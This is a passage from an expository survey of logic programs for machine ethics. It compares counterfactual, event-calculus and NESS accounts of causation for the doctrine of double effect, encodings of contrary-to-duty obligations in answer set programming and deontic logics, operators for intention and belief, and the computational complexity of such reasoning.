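The third step recomputes the consequences.

| Raid | Still true without the deaths | Does the war end? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terror | the raid, civilian target hit | no | the killing is a means, so the raid is impermissible |
| Tactical | the raid, military target hit | yes | the killing is a side effect, so the raid is permissible |

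The intervention is essential because it keeps the raid and removes only its deadly effect. In the tactical program, the raid always kills civilians. Without the intervention, someone who reasoned backwards from "no civilians died" would conclude that there was no raid and that the war went on, so the killing would look like a means in both cases.

The same test forbids Ned from diverting the trolley onto the loop, because the program contains the rule `saved ← man_hit`. For the doctrine of triple effect, Pereira and Saptawijaya also ask whether the man would have escaped the trolley if nobody had pushed him onto the track. Ned may divert the trolley only if the answer is no. The answer is no when the man was already there, because a push then has no explanation in the program. The verdicts match Acorda's, but the programmer no longer has to label a killing as intentional. Someone still has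 to choose between `saved ← man_hit` and `saved ← trolley_diverted`, but that choice is about the track and requires no knowledge of either doctrine.

The answer can also depend on the background that the first step selects. In another of Pereira and Saptawijaya's examples, lightning strikes a dry forest, the forest burns, and there are fallen leaves on the ground. A storm alone would explain this, as would a storm and a barbecue. If there was only a storm, the forest would not have burned without the lightning, but if there was also a barbecue, it would have burned anyway. Pereira and Saptawijaya work with the smaller explanation first, but a smaller explanation can be false, and in a moral case the wrong background could lead us to classify a means as a side effect.

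### When the goal would have been reached anyway

The procedure treats every harm as either necessary for the goal or a mere side effect. But a harm can bring about a goal that something else would have achieved without it. Suppose that during the terror raid a blockade is also in place, and that it would have forced a surrender a month later. Two lines add this to the terror program:

```
blockade.
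war_ends ← blockade, not terror.
```

If we remove the deaths, there is no terror, so the new rule applies and the war still ends. The counterfactual therefore fails, and the procedure classifies the killing as a side effect and permits the raid, even though the enemy surrendered because of the deaths. The verdict is also morally backwards, because the blockade made the killing unnecessary and so gives us a reason to judge the raid more harshly.

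Philosophers call this preemption, where one cause produces the effect before a backup cause can. Two sufficient causes can also act together, as in an example from Pereira and Saptawijaya, although they don't present it as a problem. Two allied countries carry out a terror raid, and the deaths caused by either country alone are enough to create terror. Pereira and Saptawijaya ask whether the war would have ended if neither country had killed civilians. It would not, so the raid is impermissible.

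If one asks about the first country alone, its killings instead count as a side effect, because without them the second country's killings would still create terror and the war would still end. The same reasoning excuses the second country. Pereira and Saptawijaya avoid this by treating the raid as a joint action by a single agent. That is reasonable for allies who planned it together, but it doesn't help with two countries that acted independently.

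In 2001, Pearl and Joseph Halpern proposed a more elaborate definition of cause, which allows some facts to be held fixed while the supposed cause is removed. In the blockade case, we hold fixed that the blockade did not end the war, then remove the deaths. The war now continues, so the deaths count as a cause. It is hard to say which facts may be held fixed, and Halpern (2025) notes that the definition has been revised twice. Sarmiento and colleagues object that it can require a world that breaks the model's own rules, as it does here, where the blockade is in place but fails for no reason. They also regard the choice of what to hold fixed as close to a policy choice, which they want to keep out of a factual question.

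### Tracing causes through events

Instead of asking what would have happened without the harm, one can trace how it came about. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, do this with a simplified event calculus, a formalism that Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986. It describes the world by fluents, which are statements whose truth can change over time, and by events that make fluents true or false. Two of its rules, shortened, are:

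```
holds(F, T+1) ← occurs(E, T), effect(E, F).
holds(F, T+1) ← holds(F, T), not clipped(F, T).
```

One rule makes a fluent true after an event that has it as an effect. Another uses negation as failure to keep the fluent true until an event ends, or "clips", it. Some events are actions, which need an agent to perform them. Others are automatic and occur as soon as their preconditions hold, unless a higher-priority event occurs instead.

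In the trolley program, both tracks consist of numbered sections. Five people are on section 4 of the main track, one is on section 3 of the side track, and one is on a bridge. The agent can throw the switch or push the person from the bridge onto section 2 of the main track. An automatic event moves the train forward one section at a time, and another makes it crash into anyone on its section, which kills them and stops the train. Intention and permissibility do not appear in any of these rules.

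The causal rules follow the same structure. An event causes a fluent if the fluent is one of its effects and holds afterwards. A fluent causes an event if it is a precondition of the event and the event occurs. These links can form chains. Berreby and colleagues also define prevention, because the agent in a trolley case saves people by stopping something from happening. One event prevents another if it removes a condition on the path to the second, the second's other preconditions hold, and the second never occurs.

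The moral rules sit on top of this model. Staying alive is a right, and an event is undesirable if it ends a right. The part of the doctrine of double effect that matters here becomes:

```
impermissible(A) ← consequence(A, E1), undesirable(E1),
                   prevents(E1, E2), undesirable(E2).
```

If the agent pushes the person from the bridge, the train crashes into that person and stops, which prevents the crash into the five. One undesirable event prevents another, so the push is impermissible. If the agent throws the switch, the train reaches the person on the side track at time 4. This second crash prevents nothing, since the switch has already diverted the train from the five. The only answer set therefore contains the switch. (In the printed trace, the train is on both tracks at time 1, because it moves forward at the moment of the switch. A priority between events then removes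 it from the main track.)

If five people are on the side track and one is on the main track, a separate rule that compares casualties forbids the switch. The push is still impermissible, but the program as printed requires the agent to do one or the other. The program would therefore have no answer set, even though the agent could do nothing.

Keeping the moral rules separate has a clear advantage in the loop case, which required new rules in Acorda. A programmer would only have to make the side track lead back to the five. The crash on the side track would then prevent a crash into them, and the same moral rule would forbid throwing the switch. Berreby and colleagues don't report this variant, but the result follows from their definitions.

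The definitions also give better results than a counterfactual test in some cases where a backup would have prevented the harm anyway. Suppose a barrier on section 3 of the main track would have stopped the train before it reached the five. The push would then pass a counterfactual test, because the five would have survived without the pushed person's death. Under the 2015 rules, the crash into the pushed person still prevents the crash into the five, so the push remains impermissible. Berreby and colleagues meant their definition to count an event as prevented only if it would otherwise have happened. The crash into the five would not have happened here, but few people would want the barrier to make the push permissible.

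Their example of a backup involves two children. Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle, and Billy would have thrown his if she had not. The bottle would have broken anyway, but only Suzy's throw breaks it, so only she is responsible. The case is harder if both throw and Billy's rock arrives a moment later. As printed, the causal rule doesn't check whether a fluent was already true before the event, so if the programmer lists breaking the bottle as an effect of Billy's rock, the program counts him as a cause too. A programmer who notices the problem can avoid it by requiring the bottle to be intact before a rock can break it. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2018), in *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics*, still listed preemption and overdetermination as future work.

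### The NESS test as a logic program

Sarmiento, Bourgne, Ganascia and colleagues took up these cases in 2022. They started from legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set" (this is not the Wright of *Rightful Machines*). On this test, a condition is a cause if some set of actual conditions that includes it was sufficient for the result, but would not have been sufficient without it. The condition need not be necessary for the result itself.

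In their main example, two factories lie near a lake that supplies a village with water. Wastewater from a factory that makes loudspeakers can pollute the lake so badly that the village's water plant fails. Wastewater from a factory that makes life-saving medicines can do the same if the plant that treats this wastewater is out of order, which it is. Suppose both factories start production at the same time. The village would have lost its water even if either one had stayed idle, so a simple counterfactual test clears them both. But there are two sufficient sets:

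- the loudspeaker factory's wastewater
- the medicine factory's wastewater and the broken treatment plant

Each factory supplies a necessary element of one set, so both are causes.

Sarmiento and colleagues express this in a language of actions and events, beginning with single fluents. An event is a direct cause of a fluent at a later time if the fluent was false just before the event, the event made it true, and it stayed true until that later time. If several alternative conditions could each trigger something, they take every alternative that actually holds and identify the events that made its parts true. They then trace the causes of those events in the same way until they reach an agent's action or a fact from the initial situation.

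| Time | Both factories start together | Loudspeaker factory starts first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | both start | loudspeaker factory starts |
| 1 | wastewater flows into the lake | wastewater flows into the lake; medicine factory starts |
| 2 | lake is polluted; water plant fails | lake is polluted; water plant fails; more wastewater flows in |
| 3 | village has no water | village has no water |
| Causes | both factories and the broken treatment plant | loudspeaker factory |

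In the second scenario, the medicine factory's wastewater would have been enough to pollute the lake, but the lake is already polluted when it arrives. The medicine factory isn't a cause, because the definition requires the fluent to be false just before. This condition, which the 2015 rule lacks, also excludes Billy as a cause when his rock arrives late. The definition therefore handles both a backup that would have acted if the first cause hadn't and one that acts too late.

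It would also correct the verdict on the terror raid. Suppose that in the program the enemy surrenders if it is terrorised or if the blockade exhausts its supplies. The supplies have not yet run out, but the deaths cause terror and the terror causes the surrender. The killing is therefore a cause of the surrender, which it must be to count as a means.

### What the proof establishes

Sarmiento and colleagues translate the definition into answer set programming and prove that the translation is sound and complete, meaning that the program derives that one event caused another if and only if the definition implies it. The proofs cover only triggering conditions written as a list of alternatives, with no redundant or contradictory ones. The misprint in Ganascia's Kantian program shows why such a guarantee is useful.

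But the theorems relate the program only to the definition. They don't show that the definition captures what people mean by a cause, or that the rules about wastewater describe a real lake. The definition also assumes that time is discrete and that the outcome of each event is certain.

A second example by Sarmiento and colleagues shows how much depends on the programmer's description. They imagine a person strapped into an electrical circuit, a scenario inspired by Stanley Milgram's experiment. The circuit has three parallel switches, any of which can complete it. Somebody closes the second switch. Later, somebody else closes the third just as another person turns on the power. The definition counts closing each of these two switches as a cause of the shock, although the second switch alone would have sufficed. They think closing the second switch earlier might affect responsibility but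 not causation.

The circuit program has a fluent for each switch, while the lake program has a single fluent for pollution above the threshold. Suppose the village draws water only at night, after both factories have discharged their waste. With the single fluent, only the loudspeaker factory causes the failure, because the lake was already polluted when the second discharge arrived. With a separate fluent for each pollutant, both factories would be causes, even though the water is the same. Sarmiento and colleagues want an account of causation that is factual and independent of policy choices, but a programmer's choice of fluents can still determine who counts as a cause.

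The definition also does not cover prevention, which Sarmiento and colleagues leave to future work. It therefore can't replace the 2015 rule against pushing the person from the bridge. The five were alive from the start, so no event makes it true that they are alive, and the push does not count as a cause of their survival under the definition.

Later papers develop other parts of the theory. *Integrating Temporality and Causality into Acyclic Argumentation Frameworks using a Transition System* (2023) applies the same action language and definition to arguments. *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (2024) allows actions to have uncertain outcomes and uses the situation calculus, another formal language for actions. *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus* (2025) returns to counterfactuals, also in the situation calculus. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid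 Dynamic Domains* (2026) considers domains that combine discrete and continuous change. *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* (2025) shows that the philosopher David Lewis's counterfactuals can define actual cause without interventions, and lists an extension to the NESS test as future work.

*AUDITA* (2026), a paper about tracing harmful outcomes in systems of several autonomous agents, narrows the gap between the two approaches. It proves that the NESS test and a modified Halpern–Pearl test identify the same individual causes in monotone models, where the presence of one condition never blocks the effect of another. In these models, a minimal cause is a smallest set of conditions that includes at least one element from every sufficient set. When the two factories start together, one minimal cause consists of both factories, and the other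 consists of the loudspeaker factory and the broken treatment plant. Each of these three conditions appears in at least one minimal cause and passes the NESS test.

This also explains why asking about the two allied countries together worked. Each country's killings were sufficient to create terror, so the smallest set with an element from each sufficient set contains both countries' killings. The blockade case isn't monotone, because terror stops the blockade from deciding the war. The two tests may therefore still give different results when there are backups.

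### Cause, blame and intention

Richard Wright divides the question of legal liability into three parts. The first is whether the defendant did something that could make them liable, such as acting negligently. The second is whether that conduct contributed to the harm. The third is whether other causes reduce or remove the defendant's liability. He regards only the second as purely factual. When both factories pollute the lake, both are causes, but a judge may treat them differently if one makes medicines or has a permit to discharge waste.

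Counterfactuals become useful again for the third part. Berreby and colleagues first check that an agent's choice is causally connected to an outcome, and only then ask how the outcome depended on the choice. The program generates alternative scenarios by changing what people did or failed to do, and applies four tests:

| Property | Question | Usual effect on responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual validity | If only this choice had been different, would the outcome have been avoided? | increases it |
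| Cruciality | Was this choice the only way to bring about the outcome? | increases it |
| Extrinsic necessity | Without this choice, would the outcome have happened whatever anyone did? | reduces it |
| Elicited necessity | After this choice, was it impossible for anyone to stop the outcome? | increases it |

They also distinguish causing a harm from enabling someone else to cause it. If John tells Pat where Sam is and Pat then harms Sam, John enables Pat's action and Pat causes the harm.

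None of these properties determines blame by itself. Suppose a driver hits someone crossing a motorway, and the next car would certainly have hit them if this one had not. Berreby and colleagues think we would not hold the driver fully liable. They compare this with a gang member who murders someone on his boss's orders and says another member would otherwise have done it. The outcome is extrinsically necessary in both cases, yet most people would condemn the murderer. The test leaves out the obvious difference that the murderer meant to kill.

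Moral judgments also depend on what a person knew. Pereira and Saptawijaya suggest examining a past decision with a compound counterfactual: if I had known then what I know now and had acted differently, would something better have followed? If the answer is no, that supports the decision. Even if it is yes, the person may be blameless, because they didn't have that knowledge at the time.

Intention is harder to recover from causes. The doctrine of double effect requires both that the harm not be a means and that the agent not intend it. Berreby and colleagues merge these conditions, arguing that using an event as a means is equivalent to intending it. But a pilot who hates the civilians and one who regrets their deaths could fly the same tactical raid, with the same causes and effects. Like Acorda's program for Ned, the counterfactual procedure and the causal definitions don't represent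 what an agent is trying to achieve, so they can't distinguish the two pilots. Some logics have special operators for representing such aims.

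## What these logics struggle to express, and what they cost to compute

The causal programs could not distinguish the two pilots by their intentions, and default rules have similar trouble representing broken duties. Someone who breaks a duty usually still has it and often acquires a new one, but a program can easily drop the original duty when it derives the new one. Richer logics can represent both intentions and broken duties, but they require more computation.

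### Duties that arise from a breach

A contrary-to-duty obligation is a duty that applies because somebody has violated another one. Roderick Chisholm described the best-known case in 1963. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours, and it ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. In fact, he doesn't go. The four sentences seem consistent, but standard deontic logic derives a contradiction from them:

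```
1. O(go)
2. O(go → tell)
3. ¬go → O(¬tell)
4. ¬go
5. O(tell)          from 1 and 2
6. O(¬tell)         from 3 and 4
```

Ann's promise and the road accident produced a similar clash, but Ann could not have met both of her obligations, whereas Jones could have done everything required of him by going and telling his neighbours. Writing the two conditionals in the same form doesn't help, because one of them then becomes redundant in the logic, although it adds information in English. If line 2 becomes `go → O(tell)`, it follows from line 4 alone, because in classical logic a conditional with a false condition is true. If line 3 becomes `O(¬go → ¬tell)`, it follows from line 1.

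One reply is that the duty to go lapses once it is too late to go, so the two duties never apply at the same time. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2025) repeats a counterexample that doesn't involve time. In this example, there ought to be no dog. If there is no dog, there ought to be no warning sign, but if there is a dog, there ought to be a sign. There is a dog. The duty to have no dog still applies, and so does the duty to put up a sign.

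In James Forrester's paradox, people ought not to kill, but if someone kills, he ought to kill gently. If Smith kills somebody, he ought to kill gently. Killing gently implies killing, so by the inheritance rule of standard deontic logic, Smith ought to kill. The same rule turns a duty to mail a letter into a duty to mail it or burn it, as Alf Ross (not W. D. Ross) pointed out.

### How a default erases the broken duty

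A programmer who thinks of moral rules as defaults might write Forrester's case like this:

```
forbidden(kill) ← not kill.
required(gentle) ← kill.
```

With the fact `kill`, the only answer set is {kill, required(gentle)}. The contradiction has disappeared, but so has the prohibition. If Smith kills gently, he does everything the answer set requires, and nothing in it indicates that he has done wrong.

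In *Contrary-to-duty obligations*, Prakken and Sergot (1996) argue that an exception and a violation need different treatment. A 1997 review of the paper uses a faculty meeting to explain the difference. You must attend, you don't have to attend if you are seriously ill, and you must inform the dean if you don't come. Illness cancels the duty to attend. If you stay away without an excuse, you violate that duty, but it still applies, along with the new duty to inform the dean.

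The program for Smith goes wrong because it uses the killing itself as an exception. Three rules keep the two ideas apart:

```
forbidden(kill) ← not self_defence.
required(gentle) ← kill, forbidden(kill).
violation(kill) ← kill, forbidden(kill).
```

If Smith kills without an excuse, the answer set now contains the prohibition, the duty to kill gently and a record of the violation. If he kills in self-defence, it contains none of them. Ordinary answer set programming can therefore distinguish cancelling a duty from violating it, provided the programmer decides which conditions do which.

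Forrester's inference doesn't arise in this program because `forbidden` and `required` are ordinary predicates, and no rule derives a requirement to kill from a requirement to kill gently. Leaving out rules like this also blocks inferences that one might want. If Ann ought to drive her neighbour to the clinic, she ought to go to the clinic, but the program won't derive the second duty unless the programmer adds a rule for it.

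### Obligations as constraints in s(CASP)

Gupta and colleagues use s(CASP), an ASP system that works backwards from a query. They write the obligation to do p as the constraint `← not p`, which discards every solution without p. People do violate obligations, so they add a condition that switches the constraint off. In the simpler of their two notations, Chisholm's case becomes:

```
← not go, not ¬go.
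← go, not tell.
← ¬go, not ¬tell.
¬go.
```

The only solution is that Jones stays at home and doesn't tell his neighbours that he is coming. If we remove the last line and let the solver choose freely, there are two solutions. In one he goes and tells them, and in the other he does neither. The program doesn't rank the first above the second, although Jones fails in his duty in the second.

Gupta and colleagues intend this result. They hold that a violation drops the obligation, as they think it would for a person, and they see an advantage in needing no special symbol for violations. In 1958, Alan Anderson proposed defining an obligation as something whose breach necessarily brings a sanction. Gupta and colleagues object that some duties, such as being kind to strangers, carry no sanction. But a program can record that someone was unkind without punishing them, as the atom `violation(kill)`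 does for Smith.

Their encoding also gives exceptions and violations the same form. Compare their rules for the asparagus example and for Forrester's paradox:

```
← not ¬fingers, not asparagus.
← not ¬kill, not kill.
```

Both constraints contain a prohibition and a condition that lifts it. Being served asparagus makes it proper to eat with one's fingers. In the second line, however, the act that breaks the prohibition also lifts it.

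A longer example by Gupta and colleagues concerns a borrowed car that is due back by noon unless the borrower has an excuse. If he falls ill and returns the car at two o'clock, the answer set contains the atom `fail_to_return_by_noon`. If he returns it at two because he was lazy, the deadline still applies and the program has no answer set, so it cannot represent a late return without an excuse.

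### Violations as penalties

A weak constraint penalises a solution that violates it but does not rule that solution out. Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023) use weak constraints to represent duties in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*. Each constraint has a weight and a priority level, and the solver minimises the total weight of the violated constraints level by level, as in Ann's choice between driving and the taxi.

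Their most instructive case is Prakken and Sergot's set of regulations for holiday cottages, which Parent and van der Torre include in their survey of test cases for reasoning about norms. A cottage must not have a fence. If it has one, the fence must be white. A cottage by the sea may have a fence. The second rule is a contrary-to-duty obligation, whereas the third is an exception, so a seaside fence can be any colour. Simplified, the encoding is:

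```
:~ ¬forbidden(fence), not by_sea.                  [1:2]
:~ built(fence), ¬required(white), not by_sea.     [1:2]
```

The first line adds a penalty of 1 at level 2 if an inland fence is not forbidden. The second adds the same penalty if someone has built an inland fence and it is not required to be white. Shared rules let the solver label each act as required, forbidden or neither. These rules exclude answer sets in which someone omits a required act or performs a forbidden one. They also add a small penalty at level 1 for every requirement or prohibition, so that the solver adds none unnecessarily.

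| Situation | Labels in the cheapest answer set | Cost at level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Inland, no fence | fence forbidden | 0 |
| Inland, fence | fence not forbidden, white required | 1 |
| By the sea, fence | fence not forbidden, no colour required | 0 |

The cost separates the violation in the second row from the exception in the third, but the labels are misleading. The inland fence is labelled "not forbidden" because the shared rules allow no forbidden act to take place, so anyone who reads only the answer set will conclude that the owner was allowed to build it. The cost shows that the owner broke a norm, but not which one if several norms have the same weight and level.

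Dyadic deontic logic, in which every obligation has a condition, keeps more of this information. Prakken and Sergot's *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations* studies systems in which a ranking of possible worlds determines what is obligatory. For an inland cottage, the best worlds have no fence, the next best have a white one, and the worst have a fence of another colour. There ought to be no fence because the best worlds have none. Given a fence, it ought to be white, because the best of the remaining worlds have a white one. Weak constraints also rank the possibilities, but the solver returns only the one with the lowest penalty among those that fit the facts, so when there is a fence, its answer omits the ideal of having none.

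Defeasible deontic logic keeps the broken duty as a conclusion. It derives duties and facts separately, so the absence of a member from the meeting doesn't remove the duty to attend. Governatori and Rotolo (2006) introduced a connective for duties that repair a violation, usually written ⊗ and read as "failing that". The rules for the faculty meeting might be:

```
r1: member ⇒ O(attend) ⊗ O(inform)
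r2: ill blocks O(attend)
```

For a member who is absent without an excuse, r1 yields `O(attend)`. The absence breaks this duty and activates `O(inform)`, so both duties appear among the conclusions. If the member is ill, r2 blocks the first duty, so no duty is broken and `O(inform)` is not activated. A dean would probably want to hear from ill members too, which requires a separate rule from absence to informing. Governatori and Rotolo's connective distinguishes excuses from violations, because an excuse stops the chain while a violation activates the next duty in it. They still describe a contrary-to-duty obligation as a special kind of exception, which sounds like the view that Prakken and Sergot reject.

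### What belief does to ordinary logic

Ganascia defended his choice of answer set programming (ASP) partly by claiming that it "can represent modal and deontic logics". The three programs he offered in support have no operators for obligation or belief and instead use ordinary predicates such as `act`, `unjust` and `maxim`. The claim is true in one sense, because a programmer can write an ASP program that searches for possible worlds satisfying a modal formula. Gupta and colleagues cite work by Mario Alviano and others that does this for the modal logic S5. But the programmer must first encode the modal logic, which none of Ganascia's programs does.

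Ganascia later co-wrote a more cautious report, *A roadmap towards ethical autonomous agents*, with Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues (2015). They consider non-monotonic logics suitable for ethical reasoning when combined with deontic logic and epistemic logic (the logic of knowledge), but warn that nesting one deontic operator inside another is delicate. To express "it is permitted that A be obligatory", they suggest naming the people involved, so that one authority empowers another to oblige a third person to do A. Gupta and colleagues exclude nested operators.

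Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and Selmer Bringsjord think that logic programs lack the expressive power for moral reasoning. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, praise the trolley programs of Berreby's group and of Pereira and Saptawijaya as among the first implementable models, but object that they are extensional. In an extensional logic, one can always replace a name with another name for the same thing. This fails for knowledge. Suppose an investigator knows that the owner of the knife is the killer, but doesn't know that the owner is Moe:

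```
1. knows(a, killer(owner(knife)))
2. ¬knows(a, killer(moe))
3. moe = owner(knife)
4. knows(a, killer(moe))            from 1 and 3
```

Line 4 contradicts line 2, although the first three lines could all be true.

The argument works against classical first-order logic with `knows` as a predicate. It doesn't apply directly to answer set programs, where different terms normally stand for different things, so `moe` and `owner(knife)` are never equal and line 4 doesn't follow. The solver treats `killer(moe)` inside `knows` only as a label. This avoids the contradiction, but the programmer has to write the rules for reasoning about what someone knows. Without such a rule, the program won't conclude that the investigator knows who the killer is when she learns that Moe owns the knife.

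Their own system, the deontic cognitive event calculus, has operators for perception, knowledge, belief, desire, intention and obligation. For example, `I(a, t, φ)` means that agent a intends at time t that φ. The formula φ can contain operators, as well as quantifiers such as "every" and "some". To prevent the knife contradiction, the theorem prover uses shadowing, which replaces each formula that begins with an operator by a single arbitrary symbol and passes the result to a first-order prover. The symbol doesn't contain the name `moe`, so the first-order prover can't substitute anything for that name. If this produces no proof, the system applies its rules for belief and obligation and tries again. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Matthew Peveler explain in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (2019) that encoding the whole proof system in first-order logic would also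 be accurate, but can be inefficient. They leave a proof of their algorithm's soundness and completeness to future work.

### Double effect with an operator for intention

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord count an act as compliant with the doctrine of double effect if it meets four conditions:

- the act is not forbidden
- its net utility exceeds a threshold
- the agent intends at least one good effect and no bad one
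- no bad effect is a means to a good one

They test the last condition by deleting every formula that mentions the things involved in the harm and checking whether the good effect disappears. In the footbridge case, deleting the pushed man leaves nothing to stop the trolley, so his death is a means. They admit the test works less well when the cause and the effect involve the same object. If someone hits a window with a bat, the test removes the window along with the bat, leaving no window to break.

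The third condition separates the two pilots. If the program includes the fact that one of them intends the civilians to die, his raid fails the test, while the same raid by the other passes. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord make the point with two self-driving cars that must each hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so when it can, so only the other car's action complies with the doctrine.

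However, an operator for intention doesn't let a system detect what anyone intends. In the trolley simulations, the programmers wrote in a background obligation to save the people on the track, and the agent's intention to save them follows from that obligation. To rule out a bad intention, the system only checks that it can't prove one, so a pilot whose hatred nobody has recorded passes the check. This check is also a form of negation as failure, applied to proofs in a richer logic.

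The condition on forbidden acts raises the same issue. As printed, its formula requires that the absence of a prohibition be unprovable, so an act that is provably not forbidden would fail. Two natural corrections are to require that no prohibition be provable or to require a proof that none exists. The choice between them resembles the one between the two negations at the railway crossing.

### Beliefs about beliefs

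Lying shows why a moral program may need nested operators. Liars usually want the listener to believe something that they themselves believe to be false. When Pablo tells the Falangists that Ramon is in Madrid, his aim could be written as:

```
B(pablo, t, ¬in_madrid(ramon))
I(pablo, t, B(guard, t+1, in_madrid(ramon)))
```

The second line nests a belief inside an intention. If the guard suspects a trick, Pablo also has to consider what the guard believes about Pablo's beliefs, which adds another level of nesting.

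Answer set programs allow a term such as `intends(pablo, believes(guard, in_madrid(ramon)))`. A guard who believes that Ramon is in Madrid will also believe that he isn't in the cemetery, so the program needs rules to draw such conclusions within each person's beliefs. The programmer can write these rules once, with a variable for the believer. But if the rules can also add layers, so that Pablo believes that the guard believes that Pablo believes something, the number of possible terms is unlimited. Most answer set solvers replace variables with terms before they start searching, so the programmer has to set a maximum nesting depth.

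To represent self-sacrifice, a logic has to distinguish an agent's beliefs about herself as such from her beliefs about a person who happens to be her. Many people would let an agent use harm as a means if it falls only on that agent, so Govindarajulu and colleagues add an exception to the doctrine of double effect for agents who know that the bad effects are confined to themselves. A passenger who knows that her plan will kill whoever sits in seat 4, but has forgotten that she is sitting there, isn't knowingly sacrificing herself. Govindarajulu and colleagues list the ability to make this distinction among their requirements, along with several operators, a time for each mental state, and quantifiers. The small logic for which they describe their algorithm meets the other three requirements but can't make this distinction.

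Epistemic logic programs extend answer set programming with an operator for knowledge. As *Knowledge And The Action Description Language A* explains, the formula `K p` is true when p belongs to every answer set in a collection called a world view. Suppose either Ben or Carla broke a window:

```
broke(ben) or broke(carla).
punish(X) ← K broke(X).
```

The program has two answer sets, one with each culprit. Without `K`, it would punish Ben in the first and Carla in the second. With `K`, it punishes neither, because neither is guilty in both. An ordinary rule applies within a single answer set, so it can't make this comparison. The method for finding a world view resembles the reduct test. As *Strong Equivalence for Epistemic Logic Programs Made Easy* (2018) describes it, one guesses which epistemic statements hold, simplifies the program accordingly, computes its answer sets and checks that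 they agree with the guess.

This handles ignorance well but covers only a small part of what nested belief requires. `K` doesn't specify an agent or a time. It describes what follows from the program as a whole, but Pablo's lie depends on what the guard believes. A programmer could give Pablo and the guard separate programs, but would then have to specify how to represent each one's beliefs in the other's program.

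### How hard the search can get

Complexity theory describes how the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size in the worst case. For a normal program, in which every rule has at most one statement in its head, a solver can check a proposed answer set quickly with the reduct test. Finding one can take much longer, since 20 independent yes-or-no choices give about a million candidates, and 60 give about a billion billion. Problems whose positive answers have short, quickly checkable proofs form the class NP. Deciding whether a normal propositional program has an answer set is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in NP. Nobody knows a method that solves all such problems quickly.

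Disjunctive programs, which allow "or" in the head of a rule, can be harder still. The reduct of such a program may have several minimal models, so checking a guess requires a second search to make sure that no smaller set also satisfies the reduct. Problems of this form, where one must find a candidate that has no counterexample, make up the class Σ₂ᵖ, on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. The table gives the standard results for programs and theories without variables.

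| Question | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Does a normal program have an answer set? | NP-complete |
| Does a disjunctive program have an answer set? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does a theory in Reiter's default logic have an extension? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Do some assumptions make the goal true in at least one answer set of a normal program? | NP-complete |
| Do some assumptions make the goal true in every answer set of a normal program? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
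| Do some assumptions explain an observation in classical logic? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can a set of nested beliefs of two or more agents be true together? | PSPACE-complete |

Reasoning in default logic is harder than in normal logic programming because defaults may contain any propositional formula, and checking whether such formulas are consistent is already hard. The difficulty of abduction depends on how certain the result must be. An agent that wants its action to achieve the goal in every answer set must find an action and then check that no answer set exists in which it fails. Requiring a minimal set of assumptions doesn't make it harder to decide whether a solution exists, because any finite solution contains a minimal one.

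PSPACE, in the last row, contains the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all the other classes in the table, and most theorists think it is larger. If they are right, no efficient general method can translate nested beliefs of several agents into propositional answer set programs, even disjunctive ones. This limits what Ganascia's claim about modal logics can mean in practice.

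Epistemic logic programs fall in between. *About epistemic negation and world views in Epistemic Logic Programs* (2019) reports that reasoning with them is on the second level of the hierarchy if they contain no disjunctions or certain other constructs, such as aggregates. Disjunction raises this to the third level. According to *A Splitting Set Theorem for Epistemic Specifications*, finding a world view generally means guessing a collection of sets of statements or trying every one, though later solvers avoid much of this work. *Solving Epistemic Logic Programs using Generate-and-Test with Propagation* (2024) combines guessing with propagation, which rules out bad guesses early.

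Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's calculus is undecidable, as they acknowledge, because it includes first-order logic, so no algorithm can determine in every case whether a conclusion follows. If a proof exists, a systematic search will eventually find it, but if none exists, the search may never end. This makes the condition on bad intentions hard to check, because an agent meets it only if there is no proof of a bad intention. In practice, the programmer has to set a time limit and assume that the agent has no bad intention if the prover hasn't found a proof of one by then.

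### The growth from variables

The results in the table apply after a solver has replaced every variable with every possible value, a step called grounding. A rule with v variables and c possible values for each has up to c^v instances. Ganascia's rule for unjust answers has four variables, two for the answers it compares and two for their worst consequences. It has at most 81 instances if the values are truth, lie and murder, 10,000 with ten values, and 100 million with a hundred. Solvers leave out many instances whose conditions can't hold, such as those that treat a murder as an answer to a question. The causal programs add a variable for time, so covering a longer period also produces more instances.

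For a fixed set of rules, this growth is only polynomial in the number of values. If the rules can also vary, deciding whether a normal program with variables has an answer set is complete for NEXPTIME, the counterpart of NP in which proofs may be exponentially long. The problem is undecidable in general for programs whose terms can grow without limit, like the nested beliefs of Pablo and the guard. s(CASP) avoids grounding by working backwards from the query. Gupta and colleagues use this to give the borrowed car a continuous clock. A solver that lists every moment in advance could not handle such a clock.

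### From worst cases to run times

These results describe how the work grows over all possible programs, so they don't determine whether an agent can decide in time. A particular moral program may be easy to solve. Ann's first promise program has no loops through `not`, so it has exactly one answer set, which a solver can compute directly. Hank can only throw the switch or watch, so there are only two solutions to compare. Even a disjunction doesn't always make a program harder. Ganascia's rule for accepting or rejecting a maxim works equally well as a pair of ordinary rules like those for Ben and Carla.

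Even a computationally easy problem can take too long to solve for its purpose. A planning assistant may have minutes to decide, but a car may have only a fraction of a second. Some solvers can stop early and return the best answer set found so far, but if weak constraints represent duties, that answer set may violate an important duty when another would have violated only a less important one.

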